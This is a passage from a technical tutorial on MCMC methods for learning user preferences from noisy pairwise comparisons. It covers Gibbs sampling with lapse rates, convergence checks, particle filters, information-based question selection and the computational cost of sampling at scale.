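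2. For every answer with zᵢₖ = 1, draw ωᵢₖ ~ PG(1, wᵢᵀxᵢₖ).
3. For every user, draw the weights wᵢ ~ N(mᵢ, Vᵢ), where Vᵢ = (Λ + ∑ₖ zᵢₖωᵢₖxᵢₖxᵢₖᵀ)⁻¹ and mᵢ = Vᵢ(Λμ + ∑ₖ zᵢₖκᵢₖxᵢₖ).
4. For every user, draw qᵢ ~ Beta(10 + number of attentive answers, 2 + number of guesses).
5. Draw the population mean μ ~ N(w̄, Σ/n), where w̄ is the average of the wᵢ. Then draw Σ from an inverse-Wishart distribution with ν + n degrees of freedom and scale matrix S + ∑ᵢ(wᵢ − μ)(wᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

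The formula in step 1 is Bayes' rule. It leaves out ω because a guess has no ω, so the sampler has to draw whether the answer was a guess before it draws ω. Step 3 leaves guesses out of both sums, so a user whose answers all count as guesses in one sweep gets a fresh draw from the population.

Step 4 relies on conjugacy, so once the guesses are labelled, updating the lapse rate only requires counting. Researchers who study exams have used this approach for years because students also guess. *An MCMC Algorithm for Estimating the Q-matrix in a Bayesian Framework* (2018) counts correct answers from students who lack the required skill and wrong answers from students who have it, then draws the two error rates from Beta distributions. *Bayesian Latent Class Regression with Interpretable Binary Profiles* (2025) combines binary hidden variables with Pólya-Gamma and normal draws, as this sweep does.

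Step 5 assumes a flat prior on μ and an inverse-Wishart(ν, S) prior on Σ. The inverse-Wishart is the standard conjugate prior for a covariance matrix, and for a single feature it reduces to an inverse-gamma prior on the variance. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) avoids using the inverse-gamma prior directly because it behaves badly near zero. Instead, the paper writes the utilities as θ = ξη, with a normal prior on ξ and an inverse-gamma prior on the variance of η. This implies a better-behaved prior on the spread of θ and keeps every conditional distribution standard. The learner could also estimate the parameters of the Beta prior instead of fixing them at 10 and 2, but their conditional distribution isn't standard, so they would need a different kind of step.

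Adding the population level doesn't have to slow a sampler much. Polson and colleagues modelled contraceptive use in Bangladesh with a separate intercept for each district, including one with no respondents. Drawing 2,000 samples took 27.3 seconds, compared with 26.1 seconds for a model without the hierarchy.

### A user with five answers

Suppose Farid has compared five pairs of films. In the current sweep, his weights are 2 for an action film and −1 for each hour of length, and his lapse rate is 20%. With these weights, if he is attentive, he should prefer the action film in each pair, or the shorter film if both are dramas.

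| Farid's answer | Utility gap in favour of his pick | Probability if attentive | Probability of a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action film over a drama one hour shorter | 1 | 73% | 15% |
| Action film over a drama of equal length | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Action film over a drama one hour longer | 3 | 95% | 12% |
| Longer drama over one an hour shorter | −1 | 27% | 32% |
| Drama over an action film two hours shorter | −4 | 2% | 87% |

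For the last answer, step 1 gives a probability of attention of

0.8 × 0.018 / (0.8 × 0.018 + 0.1) = 0.13,

which leaves 87% for a guess. The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each answer and labels the answer a guess if the number is below the probability in the last column. Suppose the numbers are 0.59, 0.07, 0.93, 0.48 and 0.34. The second and fifth answers become guesses, although the second was perfectly sensible. In another sweep it would probably count as attentive.

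Three attentive answers and two guesses give Farid's q a Beta(13, 4) distribution in step 4. Its mean is 0.76, so his lapse rate averages 24%. The standard deviation is 10 percentage points, so the next sampled value could easily be 15% or 35%. The prior outweighs the data because there are only five answers.

His answers fit better if he enjoys long films. With a weight on length of +1.5, all five of his picks would be the better option for him, and his answers would be about 13 times as probable as under the current weights. But if the weight on length has mean −1 and standard deviation 1 in the population, people who like long films this much are rare. The posterior density at +1.5 is then only about 0.56 times the density at −1, despite the better fit. A sampler therefore has to visit both explanations. The probability that his last answer was a guess also changes with the weight, and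 is only 15% at +1.5.

### Reading the output

The early sweeps depend on the starting values, so analysts discard them as "burn-in". The share of later sweeps in which zᵢₖ = 0 estimates the probability that the answer was a guess. Averaging the probabilities from step 1 over these sweeps estimates the same quantity with less random error.

If Farid's weight on action films stays at 2 and his lapse rate at 20%, averaging over every possible weight on length gives a 52% probability that his last answer was a guess. The average weight on length is about zero, and the chance that he likes longer films is close to even. The samples also show that he probably guessed if he dislikes long films and probably didn't if he likes them. Another question about two dramas of different lengths would help determine both whether he likes long films and whether he guessed.

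Pavlech and Martinková (2024) interpret their output similarly in *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis*. For each student and exam question, they average a hidden indicator to get the probability that the student really solved the question. They then add up each student's probabilities to get a score corrected for guessing and inattention.

However, such probabilities depend on how the model defines a guess. Suppose half of all students can solve a question and guessing yields the right answer 20% of the time, so 60% answer correctly. In *Item Response Theory based Ensemble in Machine Learning* (2019), students guess only if they can't solve the question, so a sixth of the correct answers are guesses. In *Bayesian Item Response model* (Gonçalves, Dias and Soares, 2017), a lucky guess can happen whether or not the student could have solved the question, so the share is a third.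 Both models give every answer the same probability, so exam data can't show which share is right. Lapses and flips differ in the same way. At a utility gap of 6, with a 20% lapse rate, an answer in the expected direction has an 11% chance of being a lapse. With the equivalent 10% flip rate, it has a less than 0.1% chance of being a flip.

The probability that a user prefers A differs from the probability that she will pick it. The share of draws with wᵢᵀx > 0 estimates the first. The average of qᵢL(wᵢᵀx) + (1 − qᵢ)/2 over the draws estimates the second, because it allows for another lapse. A system choosing a film for Farid needs the first estimate.

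### Checking convergence

Successive draws resemble each other, so 10,000 of them contain less information than 10,000 independent ones. The effective sample size measures how much less. For M draws whose correlation at a distance of j sweeps is ρ(j),

ESS = M / (1 + 2∑ⱼ ρ(j)).

If the correlation between draws is 0.9 for neighbours and decays geometrically with distance, 10,000 draws are equivalent to about 526 independent ones. An effective sample size (ESS) of 100 is enough to estimate a probability near 50% with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

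Polson and colleagues compared samplers for ordinary logistic regression on eight datasets. From 10,000 draws, the Pólya-Gamma sampler's median ESS ranged from 2,612 to 7,692 across datasets, 2.5 to 5.7 times that of the best sampler based on hidden utilities. On five datasets, the best Metropolis sampler, which proposes a move and then accepts or rejects it, produced effective draws faster than the Pólya-Gamma sampler. But its speed depended heavily on the proposal distribution. On one dataset, a slightly different distribution cut the rate from 122 effective draws per second to 2.6.

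ESS can't detect a region that the chain never visited. Analysts therefore run several chains from different starting points and compare them. If W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chains' averages, then for long chains

R̂ ≈ √(1 + B/W).

R̂ approaches 1 as the chains come to agree. With two chains, it is 1.01 when their averages differ by a fifth of the within-chain standard deviation. Pavlech and Martinková ran two chains because the starting values can slightly affect the estimates.

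Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, illustrate these checks and their limits. They modelled language models' choices as coming from a mixture of several rankings, each with its own rate of random choice, and fitted the model with a different MCMC method. They flagged 4 of 29 fits because R̂ was above 1.01, the ESS was below 100 or the sampler gave numerical warnings. They also simulated data from known parameters, which the method recovered well with up to four rankings but less well with five. One unflagged fit had an effective number of 4.89 rankings, with a 95% interval from 4.86 to 4.91. Its clean diagnostics and narrow interval are weak reassurance, because recovery in the simulations was poorer with about that many rankings. Simulating data is worth doing for any new sampler, since it also exposes programming errors.

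Polson and colleagues cite a proof by Choi and Hobert that the Pólya-Gamma sampler for logistic regression converges at a geometric rate from any starting point. *Geometric ergodicity of Polya-Gamma Gibbs sampler for Bayesian logistic regression* (2018) deals with the case of a flat prior. Neither result covers a model with lapses and an unknown population, and a geometric rate can still be very slow.

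### Drift along the scale ridge

Many models include a separate rationality parameter β, especially when all workers share one set of utilities. Gibbs sampling then needs one more step, which draws β from its conditional distribution. With a normal prior and the ωs fixed, this distribution is also normal, and Shejole and colleagues use the same identity for their model. But the answers depend only on the product of β and the utilities, so the posterior has a long, narrow ridge along which β rises as the utilities shrink. Gibbs sampling moves slowly along this ridge because it changes one factor while holding the other fixed.

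In the earlier example of one repeated question, knowing that βd was 2 still left β anywhere from about 0.35 to 5.7. Suppose about 950 answers have shown that βd is 2, give or take 5%. With d fixed, β can move by only about 5% in a sweep. Successive values of log β then have a correlation of 0.995, and the chain needs about 400 sweeps to produce one effective draw. With a hundred times as many answers, it would need 40,000, because extra data narrow the ridge without shortening it. A few hundred sweeps may look stable when the chain has covered only a small part of the ridge.

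The simplest remedy is to fix the scale by convention. Gonçalves and colleagues model students' abilities as a mixture of groups and give the largest group mean 0 and variance 1. They can then put the abilities on any scale by standardising each draw separately. Rescaling after averaging would work less well, because the average would mix draws on different scales.

Another remedy is to add a move along the ridge. After each sweep, Caron and Doucet divide all the λs by their sum and multiply them by a new total drawn from the prior. They report that this "can drastically improve the mixing". They also note that it doesn't help if only the relative values are needed, because those mix well without it. Similarly, the move doesn't help if only the product of β and d is needed, because that product is already almost independent from one sweep to the next. In the sampler of Jayasinghe and colleagues,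 drawing ξ rescales all the utilities at once.

Salimans, Paquet and Graepel had a similar problem with the level of the utilities in *Collaborative Learning of Preference Rankings*. Their sampler redraws each item's score between those of its neighbours in the user's ranking, so it found the differences between scores quickly but was slow to move all the scores up or down together. They added a step that shifts all of a user's scores by the same random amount. On rankings of sushi by 5,000 people, predictions stopped improving after about 1,000 draws, following a burn-in of 100.

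The lapse model also has a ridge, though a milder one, since large weights with many lapses can explain a user's answers almost as well as small weights with few. No convention can remove this one, because the size of the weights and the lapse rate both affect the answers. Easy questions and a stronger prior both help. For data from a Brazilian school exam, Gonçalves and colleagues capped the guessing rates at 15%, partly to help the chain converge. Such a cap is also an assumption about the students, and if it is wrong, the error will distort the estimates of their abilities.

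### Jumps between mirror images

If β can be negative, the posterior has a second peak where every utility and every β has the opposite sign. With few answers, the chain may jump between the two peaks, and averaging its draws then gives meaningless estimates. A utility gap that is 2 in half the draws and −2 in the other half averages 0. The workers' βs also average 0, which makes every worker look like a spammer.

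With many answers, the chain almost never jumps between peaks, because the workers' βs can't reverse while the utilities stay fixed, and the utilities can't reverse while the βs stay fixed. A single chain therefore looks excellent at either peak, and its predictions are equally good at both, but at one of them the ranking is reversed. Running several chains reveals the problem if they settle at different peaks. For example, if two chains give the same utility gap means of 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, R̂ is 5.7.

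Restricting the signs removes the second peak. Gonçalves and colleagues allow only positive values for the parameter that links ability to correct answers. *An MCMC Algorithm for Estimating the Q-matrix* draws its error rates from a truncated Beta distribution, so students with the required skills are always more likely to answer correctly than students without them. The lapse model has a similar restriction built in because q can't be negative.

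Forcing every β to be positive is too strict for a crowd that may include adversaries. The analyst can instead reverse all the signs in any draw where the average β is negative, which assumes that workers are honest on average but allows individual adversaries. If the prior favours honest workers, the sampler can propose reversing every sign at once and accept or reject the proposal according to the prior, which gives each peak its proper weight.

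Models with several types of user have a form of the same problem, because swapping the numbers of two types doesn't change the likelihood. Three types can be numbered in six ways, so the posterior has six matching peaks, and averaging over all of them would make the types look identical. Gonçalves and colleagues prevent this by numbering the groups after the first in order of mean ability.

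## Samplers for other models and for answers that arrive one at a time

Gibbs sampling needs a standard distribution for every block of unknowns, and many noise models have blocks without one, such as the parameters of the Beta prior on attention. The samplers in this section need only the posterior density at any chosen point, without the constant Z.

### Propose, then accept or reject

Metropolis-Hastings proposes a random change to the current values θ and then decides whether to make it. If g(θ′ | θ) is the probability density of proposing θ′ from θ, the sampler accepts with probability

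min(1, [p(θ′ | D) · g(θ | θ′)] / [p(θ | D) · g(θ′ | θ)]).

Otherwise the sampler stays at θ and counts θ again. Z cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If proposals are symmetric, g cancels too, and the sampler always accepts a move to a more probable point and sometimes accepts a move to a less probable one. For example, Farid's posterior density at a weight of +1.5 on film length was 0.56 times the density at −1, so a sampler at −1 accepts a proposed move to +1.5 with probability 0.56 and always accepts the reverse move.

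The g terms matter for quantities such as β that must stay positive. A common proposal multiplies β by a random factor exp(e), where e is normal with mean zero. The correction g(β | β′)/g(β′ | β) is then β′/β, and leaving it out would bias the estimate of β downwards.

The analyst can keep the Gibbs steps that work and use Metropolis-Hastings only for the others. To estimate the Beta parameters, the sampler would propose new values and compare how well the old and new ones explain the users' current attention rates.

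The proposal size needs tuning, since small steps explore slowly and the sampler rejects most large ones. Separate peaks are a harder problem. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, modelled answers that come from a mixture of several reward functions, which gives a posterior with several peaks. He ran 100 chains of 200 steps each and kept only the last state of each. In a small demonstration with two peaks, 100 chains of 20 steps covered the peaks much more evenly than one chain of 2,000 steps. Even coverage was correct there because the peaks were mirror images with equal probability. If one peak were much more probable, short chains could give the wrong proportions, because each chain tends to end at the peak nearest its starting point.

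### What the gradient buys

A random proposal ignores the shape of the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which physicists devised in the 1980s, also uses the gradient of the log posterior, which points in the direction of steepest increase. It treats θ as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose valleys are the probable regions. The sampler gives the ball a random momentum r, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and then repeats three updates with a small step size s:

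r ← r + (s/2)·∇log p(θ | D),
θ ← θ + s·r,
r ← r + (s/2)·∇log p(θ | D).

After a fixed number of repetitions, the sampler accepts the end point (θ′, r′) with probability min(1, exp(H(θ, r) − H(θ′, r′))), where H(θ, r) = −log p(θ | D) + |r|²/2. An exact simulation would keep H constant, so only the error from finite steps causes rejections, and the sampler can accept most proposals even when they are far from θ.

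The rolling ball helps on the scale ridge, which was 28 times as long as it was wide on a log scale in the earlier example with about 950 answers. A random walk with steps as long as the ridge's width needs about 28², or roughly 800, steps to travel the ridge's length, because it keeps turning back. The rolling ball needs about 28 steps because it keeps its direction, though each step requires a gradient.

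Gradient-based sampling suits hierarchical models that give every user a βᵢ and a lapse rate and also estimate the population's parameters. The gradient for a user's weights is the sum of the terms from each of her answers, calculated as earlier for single answers, plus a term from the prior. The method can't sample labels that take only the values 0 and 1, such as whether an answer was a guess, but the lapse formula already averages over that label, so the sampler can use the formula directly. Parameters with a limited range need a change of scale, such as log β instead of β.

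The gradient helps only if the posterior is smooth, so it is no use with a likelihood made of flat steps. The sampler also rarely moves from one peak to another if the region between them is improbable.

### Utilities and noise that both vary smoothly

Suppose Alice has firm opinions about ordinary room temperatures but unsettled ones about extremes. One model gives her utility a Gaussian process f and the logarithm of her noise a second Gaussian process g, so that

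P(A over B) = Φ( (f(A) − f(B)) / √(e^(2g(A)) + e^(2g(B))) ).

Benavoli and Azzimonti note that for several preference models with Gaussian-process utilities, one can sample from the posterior without rejecting any proposals. This model is of that kind when g is fixed, because the link function is the normal curve, but g has no standard distribution when f is fixed.

Elliptical slice sampling works for any likelihood if the prior is normal. To update g, with prior N(0, K), the sampler takes these steps:

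1. Multiply the likelihood of the current g by a random number between 0 and 1, and use the result as a threshold.
2. Draw a fresh function ν from the prior.
3. Pick a random angle α and propose g′ = g·cos α + ν·sin α.
4. If the likelihood of g′ exceeds the threshold, accept it. Otherwise, shrink the range of allowed angles towards zero and return to step 3.

As α varies, the proposals g cos α + ν sin α trace an ellipse through g and ν. If g and ν are independent draws from N(0, K), each proposal also has the distribution N(0, K), because cos²α + sin²α = 1. The proposals therefore have the prior's smoothness, and the sampler only has to check the likelihood. It has no step size to tune, and it always finds an acceptable point eventually because small angles give proposals close to the current g.

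Sampling f and g in turn gives draws of both Alice's tastes and her uncertainty at each temperature. The scale problem remains, since adding a constant c to g and multiplying f by e^c changes no probability, so the analyst has to fix the noise at one reference temperature.

### Updating after every answer

All these samplers process a finished dataset. A system that talks to a user has to update its estimate after each answer, in time to choose the next question. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, rejected MCMC for this purpose because it can need tens of thousands of iterations to converge. They fit a simple approximating distribution instead, which takes less than a second. Their method plans several questions ahead, so it has to repeat the estimation for many imagined answers before choosing a question. It uses the Bradley-Terry model without a noise parameter,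 so it doesn't estimate how reliable the user is.

A particle filter keeps the samples and updates their weights. Each of M particles is a complete guess θₘ at the user's utilities and noise, with a weight ωₘ. When answer y arrives, the filter sets

ωₘ ← ωₘ · P(y | θₘ)

and rescales the weights to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule applied to a list of guesses, and it doesn't need to revisit earlier answers.

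The weights soon concentrate on a few particles. If answers were free of errors and each one ruled out half of the remaining particles, ten answers would leave about one of 1,000. Analysts monitor this concentration with the effective number of particles, 1/∑ωₘ². When it falls below a threshold such as M/2, the filter resamples: it draws M new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, then makes all the weights equal. This removes improbable particles and duplicates probable ones.

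Resampling is safe when the unknown quantity keeps changing, like the position of a moving car, because each copy of a particle then moves differently. A user's lapse rate usually stays the same, so the copies stay identical. Even with equal weights, 1,000 independent draws from 1,000 particles would include only about 632 of them, and after twenty rounds about 90 of the original lapse rates would survive. Unequal weights speed up the loss.

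The loss is most harmful when early answers are misleading. Suppose a filter has 200 particles for a new user, Grace. In 190 of them her lapse rate is 2%, and in the other ten it is 40%. On questions so easy that only a lapse can cause a mistake, she is therefore right either 99% or 80% of the time. She answers ten such questions correctly, which lowers the probability of the 40% rate from 5% to 0.6%. When the filter then resamples, the new set contains about one particle with the 40% rate on average, and there is a 29% chance that it contains none. She then makes three mistakes in the next ten easy questions. The correct posterior now gives the 40% rate a probability of 92%, but a filter that has lost those particles gives it a probability of zero, which no further evidence can raise.

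More particles make this less likely but don't prevent it. One remedy is to add a small random change to each copy's lapse rate, which restores variety but makes the estimate slightly too uncertain unless the filter also pulls the values towards their mean. Adding random changes is the natural choice if people's lapse rates drift as they get tired. Another remedy is to move each copy with a few Metropolis-Hastings steps, which keeps the posterior correct but requires rereading all the user's answers.

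Lapses can also be handled with less computation if each particle labels every new answer as attentive or guessed and keeps a running count of both. The counts give the particle a Beta distribution for the lapse rate instead of a single number, as in step 4 of the Gibbs sweep, so copies of a particle can still become different. This can also fail over a long session, because all surviving particles end up with the same labels for the early answers.

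### How samples choose the next question

A good question has an answer that the learner can't predict but the user can give reliably. Expected information gain measures both properties. If h(p) is the uncertainty in bits of an event with probability p,

gain = h(average of P(A | θₘ)) − average of h(P(A | θₘ)),

where both averages run over the samples. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the user's tastes and noise exactly. Two nearly identical films score zero, because the learner can't predict the answer but neither could anyone else.

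When the noise level is uncertain, the gain from an answer is what it shows about the noise plus what it would show about taste if the noise were known. For example, suppose Grace's lapse rate is equally likely to be 2% or 40%, and she is equally likely to strongly prefer action films or dramas.

| Question | Bits about noise | Bits about taste, if noise were known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action film or drama, asked for the first time | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
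| The same question again | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| A question whose right answer the learner knows | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Two nearly identical dramas | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As with Erin's films, a first answer shows nothing about noise. Repeating the question shows more about noise than asking the easy one, since a lapse in either answer can cause a contradiction. A learner that assumed a fixed noise level would assign no value to the easy question and never ask it.

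Bıyık derives two versions of this criterion for a user whose noise parameters are unknown. The first counts only the middle column, because the robot ultimately needs the user's tastes, but it requires separate samples of those tastes for each possible noise level. The second counts the total, which takes much less computation but may lead the robot to ask questions just to learn about the noise. Bıyık tested the second version on 100 simulated users who could answer "about equal" when two options differed by less than some threshold, which varied between users. The robot learned the threshold while it asked questions. It did worse than a robot that knew the threshold, but better than one that forced users to choose an option. The same formulas allow for an unknown β, though this simulation didn't test that.

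Neither version measures how useful a noise estimate will be later. After Grace's first answer about films, one easy question adds only 0.006 bits to what the learner knows about her taste. An estimate of her lapse rate is more useful when it affects how the learner interprets dozens of answers. A method that plans ahead, like Wang and colleagues', could account for this if its model included a noise parameter.

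Uncertainty about noise also matters for systems that save time by choosing several questions at once. Bıyık's batch methods favour questions that differ from each other, because similar questions give redundant information about the user's taste. But if her noise is unknown, some similar questions are useful because the answers show whether she is consistent.

### Entropy pursuit, with a known error rate

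*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) analyses a case where greedy questioning is provably optimal. The user's weights on each feature determine a true answer to every question. A noise channel, which works like Dawid and Skene's confusion matrix, then changes some answers at random. The channel is fixed and known.

Let u(z) be the learner's current probability that z is the true answer. The information gained from a question is the uncertainty about the reported answer minus the uncertainty that the channel adds, averaged over z with weights u(z). With a 10% flip rate, a question that the learner considers evenly balanced gives 0.53 bits, and one where it is already 90% sure gives 0.21. If the channel misreports one answer more often than the other, the best question is no longer evenly balanced. Suppose a user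 always reports "left" when left is better, but reports "right" only half the time when right is better. The learner then gains the most, 0.322 bits, from a question where it gives left a 60% chance, though an even split gives almost as much, 0.311 bits.

The most a question can reveal depends only on the channel, not on the user's earlier answers, so planning ahead can't improve a policy that reaches this maximum every time. If the system can construct any options, it can always find an evenly balanced pair. Pallone and colleagues also simulated a policy that directly optimizes predictions of the user's later choices, and found that entropy pursuit did about as well with far less computation.

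The proof fails if the learner doesn't know the error rate. It assumes that, once the true answer is known, earlier answers don't help predict what the user will report. But if she has already made several mistakes, another one is more likely. Which questions are evenly balanced also depends on how much weight the learner gives her earlier answers, so the learner has to estimate the error rate to choose its questions well.

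### Sliders, with one parameter learned and another fixed

Bıyık also let people show how strongly they prefer one robot movement to another by placing a slider between −1 and 1. Without noise, the slider's position is

(R(A) − R(B)) / (ρG),

cut off at −1 and 1. Here R is the user's reward and G is the largest reward gap between any two possible movements. The saturation parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how large a gap has to be before she moves the slider all the way. If A is better by 35% of the largest gap, a user with ρ = 1 puts the slider at 0.35 and one with ρ = 0.7 puts it at 0.5. The model then adds normal noise with standard deviation σ and rounds the result to the nearest mark.

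The robot learns a joint posterior over the user's reward weights and ρ, and its information criterion counts information about both. Doubling all the weights doubles both the reward gap and G, so the slider position doesn't change, and ρ is identifiable. But ρ describes how someone uses the scale, not how consistent her answers are, and the noise level σ is fixed at 0.35 for everyone.

That value came from a pilot study with three men, who each answered 30 questions. Bıyık tried twenty values of σ, fitted the model to 20 of each person's answers and chose the value that best predicted the other ten. A σ of 0.35 is large enough that a user who means to put the slider at 0.35 would end up on the wrong side of the centre about 16% of the time. If another user is half as noisy, the robot gives her answers too little weight.

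Sliders would make each person's σ fairly easy to learn. When someone answers the same question twice, her two slider positions differ by an amount with standard deviation σ√2, as long as neither is near an end of the scale. Ten repeated questions would therefore determine her σ to within about 22%, whereas ten repeated choices would show only how often she contradicted herself.

### AMPLe, with an assumed flip rate

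*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents AMPLe, a method for learning how much a user values attributes of a language model's replies, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Each attribute has a weight, and the weights can't be negative and add up to one. The simulated users' answers follow a logistic curve with a reliability β that the learner doesn't know, and AMPLe doesn't estimate it. After each answer, AMPLe multiplies the probability of every set of weights that agrees with the answer by 1 − γ, and of every set that disagrees by γ. This is the update for a user who gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability γ, which the analyst sets in advance.

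Oh and colleagues argue that the usual logistic update can give biased estimates. For example, suppose a user puts a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on humour, and her β is 10, but the learner assumes β = 1. One reply is better by 1 on helpfulness and the other by 1 on humour, so the utility gap is 0.2 and she picks the more helpful reply 88% of the time. With β = 1, even a weight of 1 on helpfulness predicts only 73%, so the learner estimates that weight as 1. From the same answers, AMPLe infers only that helpfulness has the larger weight, and other questions narrow the range. Oh and colleagues prove that its estimate converges to the true weights. This is plausible for any γ below one half, because a user with a positive β picks the better reply more often than not.

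Learning β as well would also remove the bias in this example and give a better measure of uncertainty. Suppose a user picks the better of two similar replies 55% of the time, and γ is 0.1. After 100 such answers, split 55 to 45, AMPLe gives odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favour of the reply she picked more often. If the learner knew she picks the better one 55% of the time, the odds would be only about seven to one.

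The fixed flip rate also affects the choice of questions. AMPLe uses Metropolis-Hastings samples to find the pair of replies for which its predictions are closest to 50%, and these predictions depend only on which reply each set of weights favours, not on how strongly. If one pair differs in the same way as another but by a tenth as much, AMPLe rates the two pairs equally, although the user's answer about the more similar pair might be close to random.

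### Choosing whom to ask

When many people can answer, the system can also choose whom to ask. In *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013) use attributes such as age and gender to select the next person whose ranking is expected to provide the most information. They found that the standard criterion, which reduces overall uncertainty, can be a poor choice if the aim is a ranking for the whole group, and proposed one that focuses on the pair of options whose order is least certain. Their model doesn't estimate noise, so it can't be used to select a careful person over a careless one with the same attributes.

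That difference can be large. On a new question like the one about films, an answer from someone with a 2% lapse rate gives 0.92 bits about her taste, and one from someone with a 40% lapse rate gives 0.28. When workers share the same tastes, it makes sense to find the careful ones first. If two workers are each equally likely to have either lapse rate, testing each with ten easy questions would usually show which is better. Asking only the better worker from then on would make up for the 20 test questions after about 95 more.

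Chen and colleagues' Crowd-BT avoids a separate test by learning each worker's reliability as answers arrive and choosing the worker and the pair together. But a worker who makes a few early mistakes, or who has unusual tastes like Erin's, may look unreliable. If the system then stops asking her, it never gets the answers that would correct its estimate.

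## What sampling costs as users and comparisons grow

The time a sampling run takes is the time per sweep multiplied by the number of sweeps. Adding users or comparisons always makes each sweep take longer, and in some models it also raises the mixing time, so the chain needs more sweeps. If the slowest quantity has a correlation of ρ between neighbouring draws, its mixing time is 1/(1 − ρ) sweeps. Dividing the number of sweeps in a run by twice the mixing time gives roughly the number of independent draws the run is equivalent to. A run of 5,000 sweeps is therefore equivalent to about 250 independent draws if the mixing time is 10 sweeps, and about six if it is 400.

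### One sweep for a million users

Suppose a million users have each compared 50 pairs of films, and the system describes each film by 20 features. The model is the hierarchical logistic model with lapses used in the Gibbs sweep above. For each comparison, the sampler draws an attention label and, unless that label marks the answer as a guess, a Pólya-Gamma variable. Each sweep therefore draws 50 million attention labels and up to 50 million Pólya-Gamma variables.

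The sampler also has to draw each user's weights. With n comparisons and d features, building the matrix for that draw takes about n·d² operations and factorising it takes about d³. For one user this comes to

50 × 20² + 20³ = 28,000 operations.

A sweep over all users therefore takes 2.8 × 10¹⁰ operations, and 5,000 sweeps take 1.4 × 10¹⁴, or about four hours on a processor that performs 10¹⁰ operations a second. Sampling the hidden variables could easily take longer. If each Pólya-Gamma draw takes a microsecond, the draws for 5,000 sweeps take almost three days.

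The computation needed for sampling grows in proportion to the number of users, but much faster with the number of features. Going from 20 features to 200 increases the matrix work for each user about 360-fold.

Storage also becomes a problem. One draw of everyone's weights contains 20 million numbers and takes up 160 MB, so 5,000 draws would fill 800 GB. Saving only every fiftieth draw would reduce this to 16 GB. Keeping a running mean and covariance for each user instead would take about 1.8 GB, but it would hide the two competing explanations of Farid's answers.

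The work is easy to divide between machines. Once the sampler has fixed the population mean and covariance, no user's update depends on any other user's, so 100 machines can handle 10,000 users each. At the end of a sweep, each machine sends only 230 numbers, which are the sums of its users' weights and of their squares and cross-products. Dividing the work shortens each sweep but doesn't reduce the number of sweeps, which must run in order because each starts from the results of the last. Running 100 separate chains doesn't remove this limit either, since each chain needs its own burn-in.

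### Why more users need not slow the chain

In this model, the only link between users is the population distribution. Statisticians call such a model nested. Take a single weight, with variance s² across the population, and let V be the error variance of an estimate based on one user's answers alone. If the answers act like normal measurements and s² is known, the mixing time of the population mean is

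1 + V/s².

The number of users doesn't appear in this formula. If V is four times s², the mixing time is five sweeps whether there are a thousand users or a million. The chain slows when there are few answers per user, because V is then large and the sampler draws each user's weight close to the current mean.

*Scalable Bayesian computation for crossed and nested hierarchical models* (Papaspiliopoulos, Stumpf-Fetizon and Zanella, 2021) shows that a sampler can draw all the weights of a nested model in one block. With normal errors and known variances, the amount of computation is proportional to the number of observations plus the number of parameters.

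The features in this example came from outside the model. If the system also has to learn each film's appeal from the answers, users and films are crossed, meaning that each film connects all the users who judged it and each user connects all the films she judged. The mixing time can then grow with the data.

### Users crossed with items

Gao and Owen (2016), in *Efficient moment calculations for variance components in large unbalanced crossed random effects*, analysed the simplest crossed model, in which user i gives film j the rating

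Y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + e_ij.

Here μ is the overall mean, a_i is the user's generosity, b_j is the film's appeal and e_ij is noise. The user's generosity would cancel out in a comparison between two films. But the factor models described earlier have a similar structure, since the learner must estimate both the users' weights and the films' scores, and each estimate depends on the other.

Suppose R users have each rated all C films, so that there are N = RC ratings, and the learner knows μ and the variances σ_A², σ_B² and σ_E² of generosity, appeal and noise. Gibbs sampling redraws everyone's generosity, then every film's appeal. Gao and Owen give its convergence rate as

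ρ = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_E²/R) × σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_E²/C).

With 1,000 users, 1,000 films and variances of 2 for generosity, 0.5 for appeal and 1 for noise, ρ is 0.9975 and the mixing time is about 400 sweeps. With 2,000 users and 2,000 films, the mixing time is about 800 sweeps. Each sweep also takes four times as long because there are four times as many ratings, so the total computing time is eight times as long. In general, if the numbers of users and films grow together, the mixing time grows like √N and the total computing time like N^(3/2), where N is the number of ratings.

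The chain is slow because raising everyone's generosity and lowering every film's appeal by the same amount changes no predicted rating. Only the priors limit this shift, and in the example with 1,000 users they leave it with a standard deviation of about 0.02. But the sampler holds the films fixed when it redraws the users, and a million ratings then determine the users' average generosity to within about 0.001. Each redraw therefore moves the shift by only about a twentieth of its standard deviation, and a random walk with steps that small needs on the order of 20², or 400, steps to cover that distance.

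Gao and Owen also simulated the case where μ and the variances are unknown. With 1,000 users and 1,000 films, 20,000 sweeps took 57 minutes. The correlation between draws fell below one half after 801 sweeps for μ and after one sweep for the three variances. Drawing generosity and appeal together in one block only reduced the number of sweeps for μ to 790, and took more than four times as long.

Like the drift along the scale ridge, this slow mixing does no harm if the system needs only the films' ranking.

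### Collapsing the mean

*Scalable inference for crossed random effects models* (Papaspiliopoulos, Roberts and Zanella, 2018) removes the slow shift with a small change to the sampler, called a collapsed Gibbs sampler. Before it redraws the users' effects, the new sampler redraws μ from a distribution that averages over every value those effects could take. This draws μ and the users' effects together, so all the users' effects can shift against μ in a single step. The sampler then does the same for μ and the films' effects.

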